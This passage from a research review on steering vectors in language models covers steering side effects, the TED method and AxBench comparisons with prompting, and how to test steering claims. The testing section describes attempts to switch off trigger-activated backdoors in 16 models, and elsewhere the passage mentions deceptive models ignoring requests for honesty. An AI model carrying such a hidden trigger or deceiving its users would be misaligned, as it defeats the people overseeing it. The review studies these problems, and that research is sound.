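
Under the paper's assumptions, one can predict how large the sideways effect will be, but not whether it will help. A model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so different mixtures of concepts can produce the same axis. In two dimensions, an axis of (1, 1) might come from one concept along (1, 0) and another along (0, 1), or from a single concept along (1, 1). The same sideways push could then have opposite effects on two inputs that look identical by this measure.

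"Detecting and Steering Abstract Concepts in Language Models Through Token Representations" tested the hypothesis with 100 concepts, mainly in Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B. Shrinking the sideways part made the concept appear only at higher strengths, but also kept the text coherent for longer. Across pairs of inputs, the similarity of their axes had almost no correlation (−0.034) with the similarity of the strengths at which the concept first appeared.

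The second result fits the claim that individual outcomes are unpredictable but does not prove it. Cosine similarity is a simple measure, and a predictor that used the whole hidden state might do better. The cylinder is also partly a product of the method. To map it, Gao and colleagues trained several vectors for the same input, found the three directions in which the vectors varied most, and used the first as the axis. Any varied set of vectors has such directions, but Gao and colleagues also report that the pattern of successes and failures around the axis is not random.

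The hypothesis is compatible with Bhattarai and Alhanai's results because they predicted averages over whole datasets. A developer might correctly predict that a vector will reduce deception overall without knowing which prompts will lead to more deception.

### Side effects of concept words

Steering a model towards one concept can also introduce unintended ones. The most systematic evidence comes from prompts rather than vectors. *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language* (Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt, 2025) introduces TED (thesaurus error detector), a method that compares a word's effect on a model's output with the effect people expect.

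For "enthusiastic", they first asked the model for enthusiastic articles. They then took the same prompts without the word and calculated how the input embedding of the first word would have to change to make those articles more likely:

vector for a word = average gradient of log P(output written with the word | prompt without it)

"Detecting and Steering Abstract Concepts in Language Models Through Token Representations" averaged each word's vector over 100 prompts and compared the vectors for different words. Words with very similar vectors should change the output in similar ways. Three human annotators separately judged whether asking for one quality should produce the other, and the effect counted as expected only if all three agreed. An effect was a likely side effect if the two vectors were very similar but the effect did not count as expected.

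Jones and colleagues then checked these pairs on new outputs, using GPT-4 as a judge. When asked for an enthusiastic piece, Llama 3 8B wrote something more dishonest than the plain version 97% of the time. Asking for humour made the output more inaccurate every time, and asking for playfulness made it more harmful 95% of the time. One enthusiastic article about the James Webb Space Telescope presented water vapour on Mars as a mind-boggling new finding and a possible sign of life.

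The 97% figure measures how often the enthusiastic version was the more dishonest of the two, not how often it contained a serious lie. For Llama 3, the side effects TED predicted occurred 80% of the time on average. Side effects also occurred 48% of the time for pairs that people considered just as unlikely but that the researchers chose without looking at the model's vectors. TED therefore gives useful warnings, but unexpected associations are common even among pairs chosen without it.

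TED's vectors resemble the first step of training a steering vector by gradient descent, so a vector for enthusiasm might well make a model less honest too. Jones and colleagues did not test this, because they added words to prompts rather than vectors to hidden states. They suggest prompting for an "energetic" article instead of an "enthusiastic" one to avoid the dishonesty.

### Comparison with prompting and fine-tuning

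Developers can often get a behaviour by asking for it, so a steering method also needs to do better than a prompt. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the main options on 500 concepts in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. It gave each reply a single score from 0 to 2 for concept, relevance and fluency, as Scherbakov and colleagues later did, and also tested how well the methods detected the concepts in text.

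| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trained edits to hidden states) | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning with a small adapter) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (vector trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

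Prompting steered best, and its lead over ReFT-r1 was much larger in the 9-billion-parameter model than in the smaller one. The probe detected concepts almost perfectly but steered very badly. Another vector, trained only to make the desired replies more likely, steered worst, with a score of 0.026. This seems to conflict with Hewitt's view that trained vectors steer better than averaged ones. The gap between that vector and ReFT-r1 suggests that how well a trained vector steers depends heavily on the training method.

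Later work has improved on the weaker methods. *AxBench* found that sparse autoencoders were not competitive, but *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that they can outperform simple baselines, and selects a separate strength for each feature. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) designs steering to mimic the effect of a prompt and reports that it beats prompting in some cases. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (November 2026) compared a shift adapter, a light trained method, with LoRA on the same 500 concepts in the smaller Gemma. The shift adapter scored 0.867 and LoRA 0.914, a small but statistically clear difference. These scores are not comparable with those in the table because the replies were shorter and the instructions were different.

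Prompting remains a strong baseline. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), which trains vectors that act only on the prompt's tokens, retested prompting on the larger Gemma and got 1.079, almost the same as the original 1.07. The prompts averaged 93 tokens, so they were much more detailed than a one-word request.

*AxBench* probably overstates how well prompting would work against misalignment. Wu and colleagues took their concepts from automatic labels for autoencoder features, which tend to describe particular words rather than high-level ideas. A well-behaved model will mention the Golden Gate Bridge if asked, but a deceptive one may ignore a request to be honest. The relevant comparison for safety would use models that resist the prompt.

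### Testing a steering claim

The simplest control for a steering vector is a random vector of the same length, because any large enough vector can disrupt a behaviour. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues) tried to switch off backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only after a trigger, in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. A probe direction built from six questions that Anthropic had used to detect such models worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger did better, but someone who downloads a suspicious model would not know the trigger. Even at equal length, a random vector can disturb a model more or less than the steering vector does, so it also helps to compare them at strengths that degrade the model's handling of ordinary text by similar amounts.

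The prompts used for the final score should be different from those used to build the vector or choose its strength. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept, selected the best one on five instructions and scored it on five others. Without this split, steering would have an unfair advantage, because its score would be the luckiest of 14 attempts while prompting had only one. Prompts of a different kind are a harder test, because steering vectors often transfer poorly to new contexts.

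Researchers should also report results over a range of strengths, including the point at which the text breaks down. In *AxBench*, models followed instructions less well as steering got stronger, whichever method was used. With steering in earlier layers, the concept became more prominent and then less so, while in later layers it mostly kept becoming more prominent. Hewitt's vectors give another reason to test intermediate strengths, since a vector that is safe at strengths 1 and 3 might have a different effect at 2. Researchers should also report the share of prompts on which steering backfired, because an average can hide it.

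Side effects need separate tests. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* found that steering often degrades performance significantly and that many studies do not measure this or underestimate it. It recommends small versions of standard benchmarks and a measure of how well the steered model predicts high-quality text. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) introduces a suite of tests for several aspects of a steered model's performance. Tests of a vector meant to improve honesty should cover both the model's behavior and its descriptions of itself, because different directions can control the two.

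Harabor and colleagues found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss damage that steering does to written answers, so these benchmarks are not enough. Errors accumulate in longer text. If each token has a 1% chance of making the reply go wrong, a one-letter answer has a 99% chance of being unaffected, but a 200-token reply has only about a 13% chance.
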